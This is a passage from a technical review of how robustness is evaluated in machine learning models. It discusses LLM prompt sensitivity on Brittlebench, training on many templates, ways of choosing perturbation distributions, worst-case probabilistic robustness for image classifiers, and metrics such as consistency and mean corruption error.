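Later work suggests that sensitivity has shrunk but not disappeared. The format experiments of 2023 still found large gaps in bigger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with more worked examples. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured changes in how parts of the prompt jointly affect the output of 50 open models. They found that fine-tuning, scale and worked examples all reduce sensitivity. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when restyled. This may be partly because a prompt that scores close to 100% has little room to vary.

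### Brittlebench's fifteen perturbations

*Brittlebench*, from Meta, covers more kinds of perturbation than the studies of 2023. Its latest version, of October 2026, has four families:

- word-level changes: typos, dropped function words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
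- paraphrases of the question: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording

The main tests use six multiple-choice benchmarks on general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA). The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six benchmarks, with prompts that had no worked examples. The first number in each cell is the loss under the most damaging perturbation in the family, and the second is the mean loss over the family. Negative numbers are gains.

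| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level (6) | Padding (3) | Added context (3) | Paraphrase (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 / 3.2 | 1.9 / −0.2 | 1.6 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 / 5.5 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.8 / 4.3 | 5.7 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 / 2.7 | 16.5 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
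| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 3.5 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 / 3.8 | 6.7 / 3.2 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 / 3.7 | 10.5 / 8.3 | 5.3 / 1.8 | −1.9 / −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 / 5.8 | 21.6 / 9.5 | 14.8 / 5.2 | −1.8 / −2.6 |

The headline drop of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell by about half, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when the prompt was padded with quotation marks. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding reduced its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is well below the 20–25% expected from random guessing on questions with four or five options, which suggests that the model often gave no readable answer.

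Typos hurt every model's performance, but the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, and few users write that badly. Any result for typos therefore depends on how many there are. In further tests on two of the models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose.

Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these numbers describe the models of 2025. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning may help somewhat, but when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three of the word-level perturbations shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

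### The largest drop in each family

The main results table in *Brittlebench* gives only the largest loss in each family, which tends to make families with more variants look worse. If the losses in two families came from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of three points, the largest of six would on average exceed the largest of three by about 1.3 points. The same effect applies to formats. Sclar and colleagues expected that drawing 20 formats instead of ten would widen the gap between best and worst by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

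For some models, using the largest loss instead of the mean changes how the perturbations compare. Qwen3 32B's largest loss is greater under word-level changes than under padding (7.5 points against 5.4), but its mean loss is smaller (2.5 against 4.0). GPT-5's largest loss is much greater under word-level changes than under paraphrases, but its mean losses are nearly equal.

The mean also depends on which variants are in the family. Adding spaces around punctuation barely lowers most of the models' scores, so including this variant in the average makes word-level changes look milder. For the average to be meaningful outside the benchmark, an evaluator has to decide how much weight each variant should get. The same applies to the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

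### Who writes the paraphrases

Paraphrases seem nearly harmless for most of the models, but this may be because GPT-4o wrote them. The researchers point out that a language model may replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing that is easier for other models. The results only partly fit this explanation. Both Llama 3.1 models gained about two to three points from paraphrases, but GPT-5 lost five, and Llama 3.1 70B lost three to four when the prompt contained worked examples.

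Human annotators gave about 98% of the paraphrases one of the top two quality marks out of five, but even an excellent paraphrase can be easier than the original. A better test of difficulty would compare GPT-4o's paraphrases with ones that people wrote for the same questions. An earlier study that *Brittlebench* cites found that human rewordings of instructions consistently lowered scores, so the losses here may be small partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

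### Combined perturbations

Users who make typos may also leave stray spaces and line breaks. To see how perturbations combine, the Meta researchers applied them in pairs to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did, and the two perturbations in a pair rarely cancelled each other out.

The order of the two perturbations in a pair also mattered, as it does with blur and noise in an image. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words produces "HelloWorld", whereas merging first produces "Helloworld". The 45% figure is the worst result from one model on one benchmark, and it does not show how much a typical pair would lower performance.

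### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Average accuracy losses can hide changes that offset each other. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there", each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but around fifty answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

*Brittlebench* captures such changes by splitting the variance of a model's results into two parts. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that the model answers correctly. Then

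total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ measures item difficulty, because it is large when some questions are hard in every version and others are easy in every version. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures prompt sensitivity, because it is large when the model answers the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by total variance.

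Suppose two models average 80% accuracy. One answers eight of ten questions correctly in every version of the prompt and the other two in none. Its total variance is 0.16, all of it from item difficulty, so its brittleness is 0. The other model answers each question correctly in 80% of the versions. Its total variance is also 0.16, but all of it comes from the prompt, so its brittleness is 1.

By this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Harsher perturbations would also raise the figures, so they can be compared only between models tested on the same set of perturbations.

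A share of the variance is a poor measure of how often a model fails. If a model answers 99% of versions correctly and its rare errors are scattered across questions, its brittleness is close to 1, although rewording rarely causes an error. A model that gets half the questions right in every version and the other half wrong in every version has a brittleness of 0.

On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompt. The researchers attribute this to saturation. In their view, most models can now answer the questions, so the remaining variance mainly reflects sensitivity to form. Guessing could produce the same pattern, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option for each wording. Smaller models may often have to guess on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

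### Changes in ranking

The researchers also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. In 63% of cases, a single perturbation changed the order. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original and new orders for some of the perturbations.

| Perturbation | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
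| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrases | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Quotation marks | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks | 0.63 | 0.74 |

With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving one model down three places gives 0.66. So the 63% includes many minor changes, some of them probably between models with nearly equal scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, are only 1.7 points apart in average clean accuracy. Quotation marks and line breaks cause more serious reordering.

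The perturbations that lower accuracy most are not always the ones that change the ranking most, because changes in ranking depend on how unevenly a perturbation affects the models. Typos lowered the accuracy of each of the six models by between 7 and 9 points, so their order stayed mostly the same. Line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 8 points but slightly raised that of two other models.

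### Training on many templates

Developers can try to reduce this sensitivity by training a model on several templates for the same task. Sadrieh tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with no previous instruction tuning. The models were trained on 48 datasets, either with one template per dataset or with a shuffled mixture of about five. They were then tested on 11 other datasets, with different tasks and templates. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The single-template scores are averages over three runs with different templates.

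| Model | Mean, one template | Mean, many | Worst template, one | Worst template, many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.2 | 52.2 | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.7 | 54.8 | 37.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 59.9 | 37.6 | 43.4 |

Training on many templates raised the mean by 2 to 6 points and the worst-template score by 3 to 7. It also took several times as many training steps. The extra steps could explain part of the gain, although Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training in initial tests. Adding a template did not always help. The worst-template score of Llama 3.2 1B was 27.4 with one template, 32.6 with two, 26.9 with three and 37.5 with all of them.

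Averaged over all the training methods in the thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% of the mean score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. Much of the variation was specific to particular questions. For example, if one template works only for question 1 and another only for question 2, both average 50%, so comparing template averages shows no sensitivity. Sadrieh estimates that such comparisons miss 54% of the variation on individual questions.

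To reduce that variation, Sadrieh kept only the changes to each parameter that agree with the majority direction across templates. In an ordinary average, opposing changes partly cancel out, and in one model at least two templates produced opposing changes for 57% of the parameters. The method roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two smallest models but did little for their worst-template scores. One of the method's two versions beat the shuffled mixture by about two points on Llama 3.2 1B, but otherwise neither did better than the mixture. The advantage on individual questions disappeared in the larger models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

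The gains were much larger on familiar templates. On new questions from the training datasets, in templates used during training, the mixture raised the worst-template score of Llama 3.2 1B by 22 points, from 44.2 to 66.2, compared with 3 points on the unseen tasks and templates. The tasks also differ, so the templates may not explain the whole difference, but image classifiers showed a similar pattern when their training resembled the test corruptions. Testing how a model handles new wordings therefore requires templates that the developers did not train on.

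## What can be done when the real distribution of perturbations is unknown?

An evaluator rarely knows how often each perturbation will occur in real use, but most researchers have assumed a distribution. Of the 15 studies of probabilistic robustness that Zhao lists, 12 use random noise inside a norm ball, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in text.

An evaluator in this position has at least four options, and the invented example of ten prompt templates shows how they differ. Model A scores 90% under nine of the templates and 30% under the tenth, while Model B scores 80% under all ten. The evaluator doesn't know how many users write in the tenth format.

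| Option | What the evaluator has to defend | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume a convenient distribution, such as equal shares | That equal shares are a fair substitute for real use | A 84, B 80 |
| Model the process that produces the formats | That future users will write like those in the logs | A 78, B 80, if a fifth of logged requests use the tenth format |
| Report several distributions | That the list covers the plausible cases | A ahead at equal shares, B ahead at a fifth |
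| Take the least favourable member of a set | Where the set ends | A 78, B 80, if no format may exceed a fifth; A 30, B 80, with no limit |

### Assuming one distribution, or several

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) recommends assuming a standard distribution when there is no information about the real one. Assuming a distribution makes stronger guarantees possible. *PROVEN* (2018) uses a description of the noise to certify the probability that a classifier's answer stays the same. Its certificates improved on worst-case ones by up to about 75%, but they hold with at least 99.99% confidence rather than certainty. They don't cover noise that doesn't fit the description.

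*Position Paper* (2026), which concerns optimisation software, accepts a success probability as meaningful if the perturbation model is explicit and the estimate comes with confidence information. But confidence information doesn't make up for a wrong perturbation model, because an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) shows how misleading such an interval can be, using 1,000 simulated observations from a distribution that deviated randomly from the one of interest. The usual formula gave about a quarter of the true variance of the mean, so the interval should have been about twice as wide. Collecting more observations from the same wrong distribution would not remove the extra error.

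Reporting results under several distributions helps only if the distributions differ in ways that affect the models. Wang and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers and found the same ranking under Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, but a different one under mild motion blur. All three kinds of noise change each pixel independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking would hold under other perturbations.

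### Modelling the source of the errors

Some applications come with information about their own errors. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, use it to give each input its own distribution of plausible errors, pₓ. They define the *real-world-robustness* of a prediction as

P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ), with δ drawn from pₓ

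The evaluator estimates this probability by sampling from pₓ.

For measured quantities, pₓ can be a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix describes how large the errors are and which ones tend to occur together. For categories, Scher and Trügler suggest a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each value changing into each other value. They describe this matrix as symmetric, but real errors may be more common in one direction. If "employed" is the default on an insurance form, more unemployed applicants will probably be recorded as employed than the reverse.

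Scher and Trügler's most realistic example is a small neural network that predicts whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, is above or below 10 km. Its inputs are ten weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 25 km. For each hour, ERA5 supplies a best estimate and ten alternative versions that represent its uncertainty. They computed a covariance matrix from the ten versions for each hour, so the assumed errors were larger when ERA5's estimate was more uncertain.

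For many hours, the real-world-robustness was close to 1, and it never fell below 0.5. A value of at least 0.5 is expected if the boundary between the two predictions is nearly flat on the scale of the errors, because a symmetric distribution centred on the input then leaves at least half of the draws on the original side. Ten versions are also few for ten variables. A covariance matrix estimated from them in the usual way has no spread in at least one direction, so the test includes no errors in that direction.

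Real-world-robustness also does not depend on whether the prediction was right, so a model that always predicted good visibility would score 1. Scher and Trügler have in mind cases where the right answer is hard to establish, such as an insurer that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would not have changed the decision.

The assumed covariance can matter a lot. Replacing independent errors with randomly correlated ones of the same total variance changed the scores of individual flowers on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, but the same change made little difference on Ionosphere, a radar dataset with 32 measurements per item.

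The error of an estimated proportion depends on the number of draws, not on the number of dimensions. Scher and Trügler nevertheless restrict their method to inputs with few dimensions, because they argue that sampling cannot explore a large space. Specifying the distribution is a harder problem than sampling from it. A full covariance matrix for one CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million distinct entries, and few evaluators have the data to estimate them. They can instead model the process that produces the perturbations with a few parameters, such as the brightness of the scene and the speed of the camera. For a chatbot, they can count misspellings and layouts in a sample of real requests. Zhao recommends matching the distribution to the system's operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use, and notes that this has to be done case by case.

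### The least favourable member of a set

Without such data, an evaluator may still be able to rule out some distributions and can then report the model's worst score across those that remain. Statisticians call the distribution that gives this score the *least favourable distribution*.

The limits of the set largely determine the result. If no template may account for more than a share c of requests, and c is at least 10%, A's lowest possible mean is 90 − 60c. This gives 81 with a limit of 15%, 78 with 20% and 30 with no limit. B scores 80 throughout, so A is ahead only with the 15% limit.

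Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann argue that the possible shifts must be restricted, since no statistical finding holds under arbitrary shifts. They say an analyst can either choose in advance how large a shift to allow, or measure how much real datasets differ and allow shifts of about that size. An evaluator of language models could, for instance, compare the mix of formats that different customers send. An analyst can also restrict the kind of shift, for example by letting the share of night images vary freely while keeping the distribution of noise in a night image fixed.

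A less pessimistic approach, also theirs, treats the shift as random. If every possible weighting of the ten templates is equally likely, the tenth has a share above one sixth with probability (5/6)⁹, or about 19%, so A is ahead with probability of about 81%. This approach requires an assumption about how distributions vary, which may be no easier to defend than an assumption about the distribution itself.

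When an evaluator compares models, it matters whether the same distribution is worst for all of them. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H₂ Synthesis* (2026), a control theory study, describes a set of distributions in which one is worst for every controller. Every controller's cost rises or stays the same as the disturbances grow, so the worst distribution is the one with the largest disturbances. For other sets, the worst distribution depends on the controller.

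Classifiers generally belong to the second case because they have different weaknesses. If one model fails only on the tenth template and another only on the first, no single group of users is the worst for both. The least favourable scores then show how badly each model could do, but not which would do better with the same users.

### Non-parametric probabilistic robustness

Wang and colleagues apply this approach to image classifiers. They define the *non-parametric probabilistic robustness* (NPPR) of a model f at an image x with label y as

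NPPR(x, y) = inf over ω in P of Pr( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from ω

Here ω is a distribution of perturbations and P is the admissible set, whose members all stay within the budget. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that the probability reaches or approaches. "Non-parametric" means that the distributions don't have to belong to a particular family, such as the Gaussian. The model's score is the average over images.

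Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution in P,

worst-case robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ robustness under the fixed distribution

The first inequality holds because the worst-case score cannot exceed the score under any distribution within the budget, including the lowest of those scores. The second holds because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value for any one member.

If P contains every distribution within the budget, NPPR equals the worst case, because some of these distributions put all their probability on a single perturbation. If any perturbation within the budget makes the model get an image wrong, the least favourable distribution draws such a perturbation every time, and the score for that image is 0. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng et al., 2020) trains models against worst-case distributions and addresses the same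 problem by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

Excluding single points is not enough to prevent the collapse. Wang and colleagues prove that NPPR is strictly above the worst case for continuous distributions only if the damaging perturbations have zero volume. In an ordinary neural network they usually have some volume, because the class scores vary continuously with the pixels. If one perturbation gives a wrong class a strictly higher score than every other class, all sufficiently similar perturbations do too. The network therefore misclassifies almost every time when perturbations are drawn from a narrow enough bell curve around that one.

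To keep the score above the worst case, the evaluator has to limit how concentrated a distribution may be. Suppose 2% of the perturbations in the norm ball fool the model, and no perturbation may be more than ten times as likely as under uniform sampling. Under the least favourable distribution, the model then fails on 20% of draws. If the limit is fifty times, the model fails on every draw.

### How the estimator searches

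Nobody can check every distribution in P, so Wang and colleagues search within a flexible family, the Gaussian mixtures. A mixture consists of K bell-shaped distributions, each with its own mean and covariance, and a probability of choosing each one. The search works as follows:

1. The classifier, which stays unchanged throughout, converts a training image into internal features.
2. A small additional network turns these features into the means, covariances and probabilities of a mixture. In the main experiments, the probabilities depend on the image's label instead.
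3. The program draws a perturbation from the mixture as a list of 128 or 256 numbers, enlarges it to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and compresses it so that no pixel value changes by more than the budget.
4. The classifier labels the perturbed image. Gradient descent then adjusts the small network to reduce the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival.
5. After 50 passes through the training images, the program draws new perturbations for the test images that the classifier gets right without any perturbation. The share it still gets right is the estimate.

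Choosing one of the K distributions is a discrete step, so it has no gradient. During training, the program therefore uses a weighted blend of all K, which gradually approaches a single choice.

The distribution that Wang and colleagues describe as learned from data is learned from ordinary labelled images, without any recorded sensor noise or other real perturbations. It therefore describes the classifier's weaknesses rather than estimating the perturbations a camera produces.

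### A reversal between two networks

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255 per pixel value. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are networks of the same type with 18 and 50 layers. All columns except clean accuracy give performance relative to clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
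| ResNet18 | 87.72 | 95.28 | 97.21 | 95.13 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 90.75 | 92.42 | 94.94 | 92.23 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet50 | 91.13 | 94.20 | 96.25 | 94.02 | 81.32 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | 92.28 | 89.08 | 93.36 | 88.76 | 74.53 | 0.00 |

ResNet18 scores two to three points higher than ResNet50 under each type of noise but more than ten points lower under the learned distribution. AutoAttack, the strongest search, reduces both scores to zero, so it cannot rank the two models.

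The reversal depends on dividing by clean accuracy. Over all test images, accuracy under Gaussian noise is 83.6% for ResNet18 and 83.9% for ResNet50. ResNet50 is also slightly ahead under uniform and Laplace noise. Someone who only wants the model that makes fewer mistakes would therefore choose ResNet50 in every case.

### How close the search comes to the minimum

The search for the least favourable distribution can only overestimate the minimum score, and it does so whenever it misses that distribution. Wang and colleagues present NPPR as an answer to how robust a model is "at least". As defined, NPPR is a lower bound on the model's robustness under any real distribution in the admissible set, but an estimate of it may not be.

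Part of the gap between the two networks comes from unequal searches. In the main experiments, each model supplied the features for the search for its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also exchanged the features between models:

| Source of the features | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model's own | 76.27 | 86.81 | 10.54 |
| VGG16 | 76.60 | 80.66 | 4.06 |
| ResNet18 | 76.27 | 80.12 | 3.85 |
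| WideResNet50 | 82.40 | 84.21 | 1.81 |
| ResNet50 | 86.41 | 86.81 | 0.40 |

With ResNet50's features, the search gives all four classifiers a score between 86 and 87, so these features seem to produce a weak search against any of them. With ResNet18's features, ResNet50's score falls to 80.12, which must be closer to its true minimum than 86.81. ResNet50 stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks from more than ten points to about four when we compare the lowest score found for each model.

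Other results show that the search also misses much worse distributions for ResNet18. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the distribution depend on the image can never raise the minimum, because the allowed distributions still include those that do not depend on it. With seven Gaussians, however, their estimate of the minimum was 73.25 without dependence on the image and 84.17 with it, so the second estimate is at least 10.9 points too high. The 76.29 in the main results comes from a distribution that depends on both image and label. It is at least 11.4 points too high, because a distribution that depended only on the label scored 64.88.

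Because of the interpolation step, the search misses even lower scores. When it worked directly on the pixels, ResNet18's score fell as low as 36.92. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments because it was slow, unstable and hard to extend to larger images. The smooth perturbations they used instead are only a small part of what the budget allows. They exclude independent pixel noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions and so cannot be interpolated from 256 numbers. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimates will be lower than the scores under Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise. In the experiments, though, they were lower for all four models on each of three datasets.

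Dong and colleagues had obtained far lower scores at half the budget, 8/255. They fitted a distribution of perturbations to each test image by transforming a Gaussian so that it stayed within the budget. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier got none of the perturbed images right. When a second network generated the distributions, the classifier's accuracy was 9% to 10%. At the same budget, Wang and colleagues' estimate for ResNet18 was 91%. The classifiers differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points. Dong and colleagues' method could change each pixel separately, and its reward for entropy was small enough to allow very damaging distributions. Both results are scores under a distribution chosen to lower accuracy within the same budget, so "least favourable" means little unless the evaluator also states which set of distributions was searched and how.

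Wang and colleagues argue that the learned distribution reflects weakness to natural corruptions better than fixed noise does. Their CIFAR-10 results with mild corruptions are mixed. ResNet50 keeps more of its clean accuracy than ResNet18 under salt-and-pepper noise (88.02 to 83.63) and motion blur (76.45 to 73.65), in line with the learned distribution. Under JPEG compression, ResNet18 keeps more (97.31 to 95.93), and the order of all four models is the same as under Gaussian noise. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so neither kind of agreement is strong evidence.

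## What should be scored on each perturbed input?

Most of the results so far concern correctness, but researchers also record whether the answer changed, how much the model's confidence changed, how much accuracy fell, or how large a perturbation had to be to cause an error. These measures capture different properties, and a poor model can score well on almost any of them.

| Measure | What the evaluator computes | How a poor model can score well |
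| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Share of perturbed inputs with the right answer | The test items are easy |
| Unchanged output | Share of perturbed inputs with the same answer as the clean input | It always gives the same answer |
| Change in confidence | How far the probability of an answer moves | It gives every class the same probability |
| Absolute drop | Clean accuracy minus accuracy on perturbed inputs | It guesses |
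| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by clean accuracy | It guesses |
| Smallest damaging perturbation | Size at which the answer first becomes wrong, averaged over inputs | It is very hard to fool on a few inputs and easy to fool on the rest |
| Area under an accuracy curve | Accuracy added up over a range of perturbation sizes | Its accuracy is mediocre but falls slowly |

Correctness, unchanged output and change in confidence can each be scored on a single perturbed input. The other measures need results from a whole test set or from several perturbation sizes.

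### Staying right and staying the same

Suppose a photograph shows a stop sign, and the evaluator compares the model's answer to the clean photograph with its answer to a noisy copy. There are five possible outcomes:

| Clean photograph | Noisy copy | Correct? | Unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Stop | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | Yield | No | No |
| Yield | Yield | No | Yes |
| Yield | Stop | Yes | No |
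| Yield | Speed limit | No | No |

*Consistency* is the share of answers that stay the same when the input is perturbed. Like Scher and Trügler's real-world-robustness, it does not measure whether the answers are right. A model that calls every stop sign a yield sign, with or without noise, scores 100% on consistency and 0% on correctness.

The two scores are still related, because an unchanged answer is as right or wrong as before. Accuracy on the perturbed inputs can therefore differ from clean accuracy by at most the share of answers that changed. If clean accuracy is 90% and 3% of answers change, accuracy on the perturbed inputs is between 87% and 93%. Consistency gives no information about correctness without the clean accuracy.

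The great practical advantage of consistency is that it needs no labels. An evaluator can compute it on a million unlabelled photographs from the cars that will use the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich also argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. They built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure them. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next. In one type of sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For m sequences of n frames, the *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes:

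FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ 1[ f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of steps when the picture's scale changed gradually. Noisy frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean photograph instead of the previous frame.

Comparing a network's answers on neighbouring frames measures flicker, or how often the answer changes, which can be quite different from how often it is wrong. In a sequence of 31 frames, a network that is right on the first frame and gives the same wrong answer on the other 30 changes its answer once in 30 steps, or 3.3%. A network that is wrong only on the tenth frame changes its answer twice, or 6.7%.

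Rankings by consistency and by correctness sometimes differ because of the perturbations used, not the metric. ResNet-18 does better than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C's corruptions, but VGG-19 changes its answer less often on ImageNet-P. VGG-19's lead comes entirely from translation, rotation, tilt and scaling, which ImageNet-P includes and ImageNet-C lacks. On the six perturbation types that the benchmarks share, both networks' flip probabilities average about 77% of AlexNet's.

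Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is a cleaner example because the images stay the same. Adding it to VGG-19 slightly lowered the average flip probability, from 66.9% to 65.1% of AlexNet's. But it worsened a related score, which measures how much the network's five most likely classes change places, from 78.6% to 80.5%. So whether it made this network more stable depends on how many answers the user sees, one or five.

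For generated text or code, requiring identical output is usually too strict, since two different Java programs can do the same job. Ackerman and colleagues, who studied COBOL translation, instead applied a dozen checks to the Java code, such as whether it compiles, and found that the result of at least one check changed for about 29% of perturbations. This figure depends on the number of checks. If twelve independent checks each changed 3% of the time, at least one would change 31% of the time.

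The 29% also includes improvements. One perturbation often changed whether a parser could read the translated Java code, mostly from unreadable to readable. Ackerman and colleagues count these improvements as a lack of robustness. That makes sense for a developer who wants predictable output, but less so for a customer who wants working programs.

### Changes in confidence

A model's confidence can fall sharply while its answer stays the same. Suppose a deepfake detector gives a fake picture a 0.95 probability of being fake, and a slightly altered copy 0.55. If it answers "fake" whenever the probability is above 0.5, both answers are right, but a slightly larger perturbation might change the second answer.

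Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, propose a score that captures such changes. They count a model as robust at an input x if the probability of the predicted label ŷ never moves by more than a bound b:

| P(ŷ | x + δ) − P(ŷ | x) | ≤ b  for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The *robust ratio* is the share of inputs for which this holds. The researchers tested three deepfake detectors on 7,680 images, half of them fake, and on some two-second videos, using three kinds of attack. The detectors had similar adversarial accuracy but different robust ratios, and the size of the differences depended on how much change the researchers allowed. An attack tries only a few of the perturbations that the definition covers, so a measured robust ratio may be too high. An evaluator who samples perturbations could instead report the share of draws that move the probability by no more than b.

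Like consistency, the robust ratio does not measure whether the answer is right, so a detector that gives every picture a probability of 0.5 gets a perfect score.

The robust ratio also depends on the scale of a model's confidence. Many two-class classifiers compute a raw score z and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a perturbation lowers z from 3 to 1, the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.731, a change of 0.222. If the developer divides every raw score by ten, no score changes sign, so every answer stays the same. But the two probabilities become 0.574 and 0.525, a change of 0.049. With b = 0.1, the classifier fails before the division and passes after it. Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of their metrics because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their probabilities match how often they are right.

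Another option is to record the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how close the model came to changing its answer. But dividing all scores by ten also divides the margin by ten, so margin sizes can be compared between models only if their scores are on a common scale.

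### ImageNet-C's mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

The average over the 15 corruption types is the *mean corruption error* (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

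Normalising in this way can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the error rates are in per cent and there are only two corruptions:

| Model | Corruption 1 | Corruption 2 | Mean error | Normalised error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 50 | 90 | 70 | 1 |
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 | (20/50 + 60/90)/2 = 0.533 |
| B | 28 | 50 | 39 | (28/50 + 50/90)/2 = 0.558 |

Model B has the lower mean error, but model A has the lower normalised error. Dividing by 50 and 90 makes each point of error on corruption 1 count 1.8 times as much as a point on corruption 2, so A's 8-point lead on corruption 1 outweighs B's 10-point lead on corruption 2.

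The choice of baseline can decide the ranking. In the example, A is ahead whenever the baseline's error on corruption 2 is more than 1.25 times its error on corruption 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, which is true if the aim is only to put the corruptions on a similar scale.

AlexNet's error rates range from 56.5% for changes in brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so a point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much in the mCE as a point on impulse noise. This weighting is unrelated to how common or serious changes in brightness are.

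*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports both the mCE and the plain average, so readers can check whether normalising changes the ranking. It also points out that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. Its AlexNet baseline figures come from an earlier paper, and two mCEs are directly comparable only if they use the same baseline figures.

### Drops in accuracy

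A network may make few errors on corrupted images simply because it makes few errors on any images. To separate the effect of corruption from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [ E(s, c) − E(clean) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

Suppose the clean error rates in the example are 40% for AlexNet, 15% for A and 25% for B. Corruption adds 10 and 50 points to AlexNet's error rate, 5 and 45 to A's, and 3 and 25 to B's. The relative score is 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B. B now scores much better than A, although it makes more errors on clean images and almost as many on corrupted ones.

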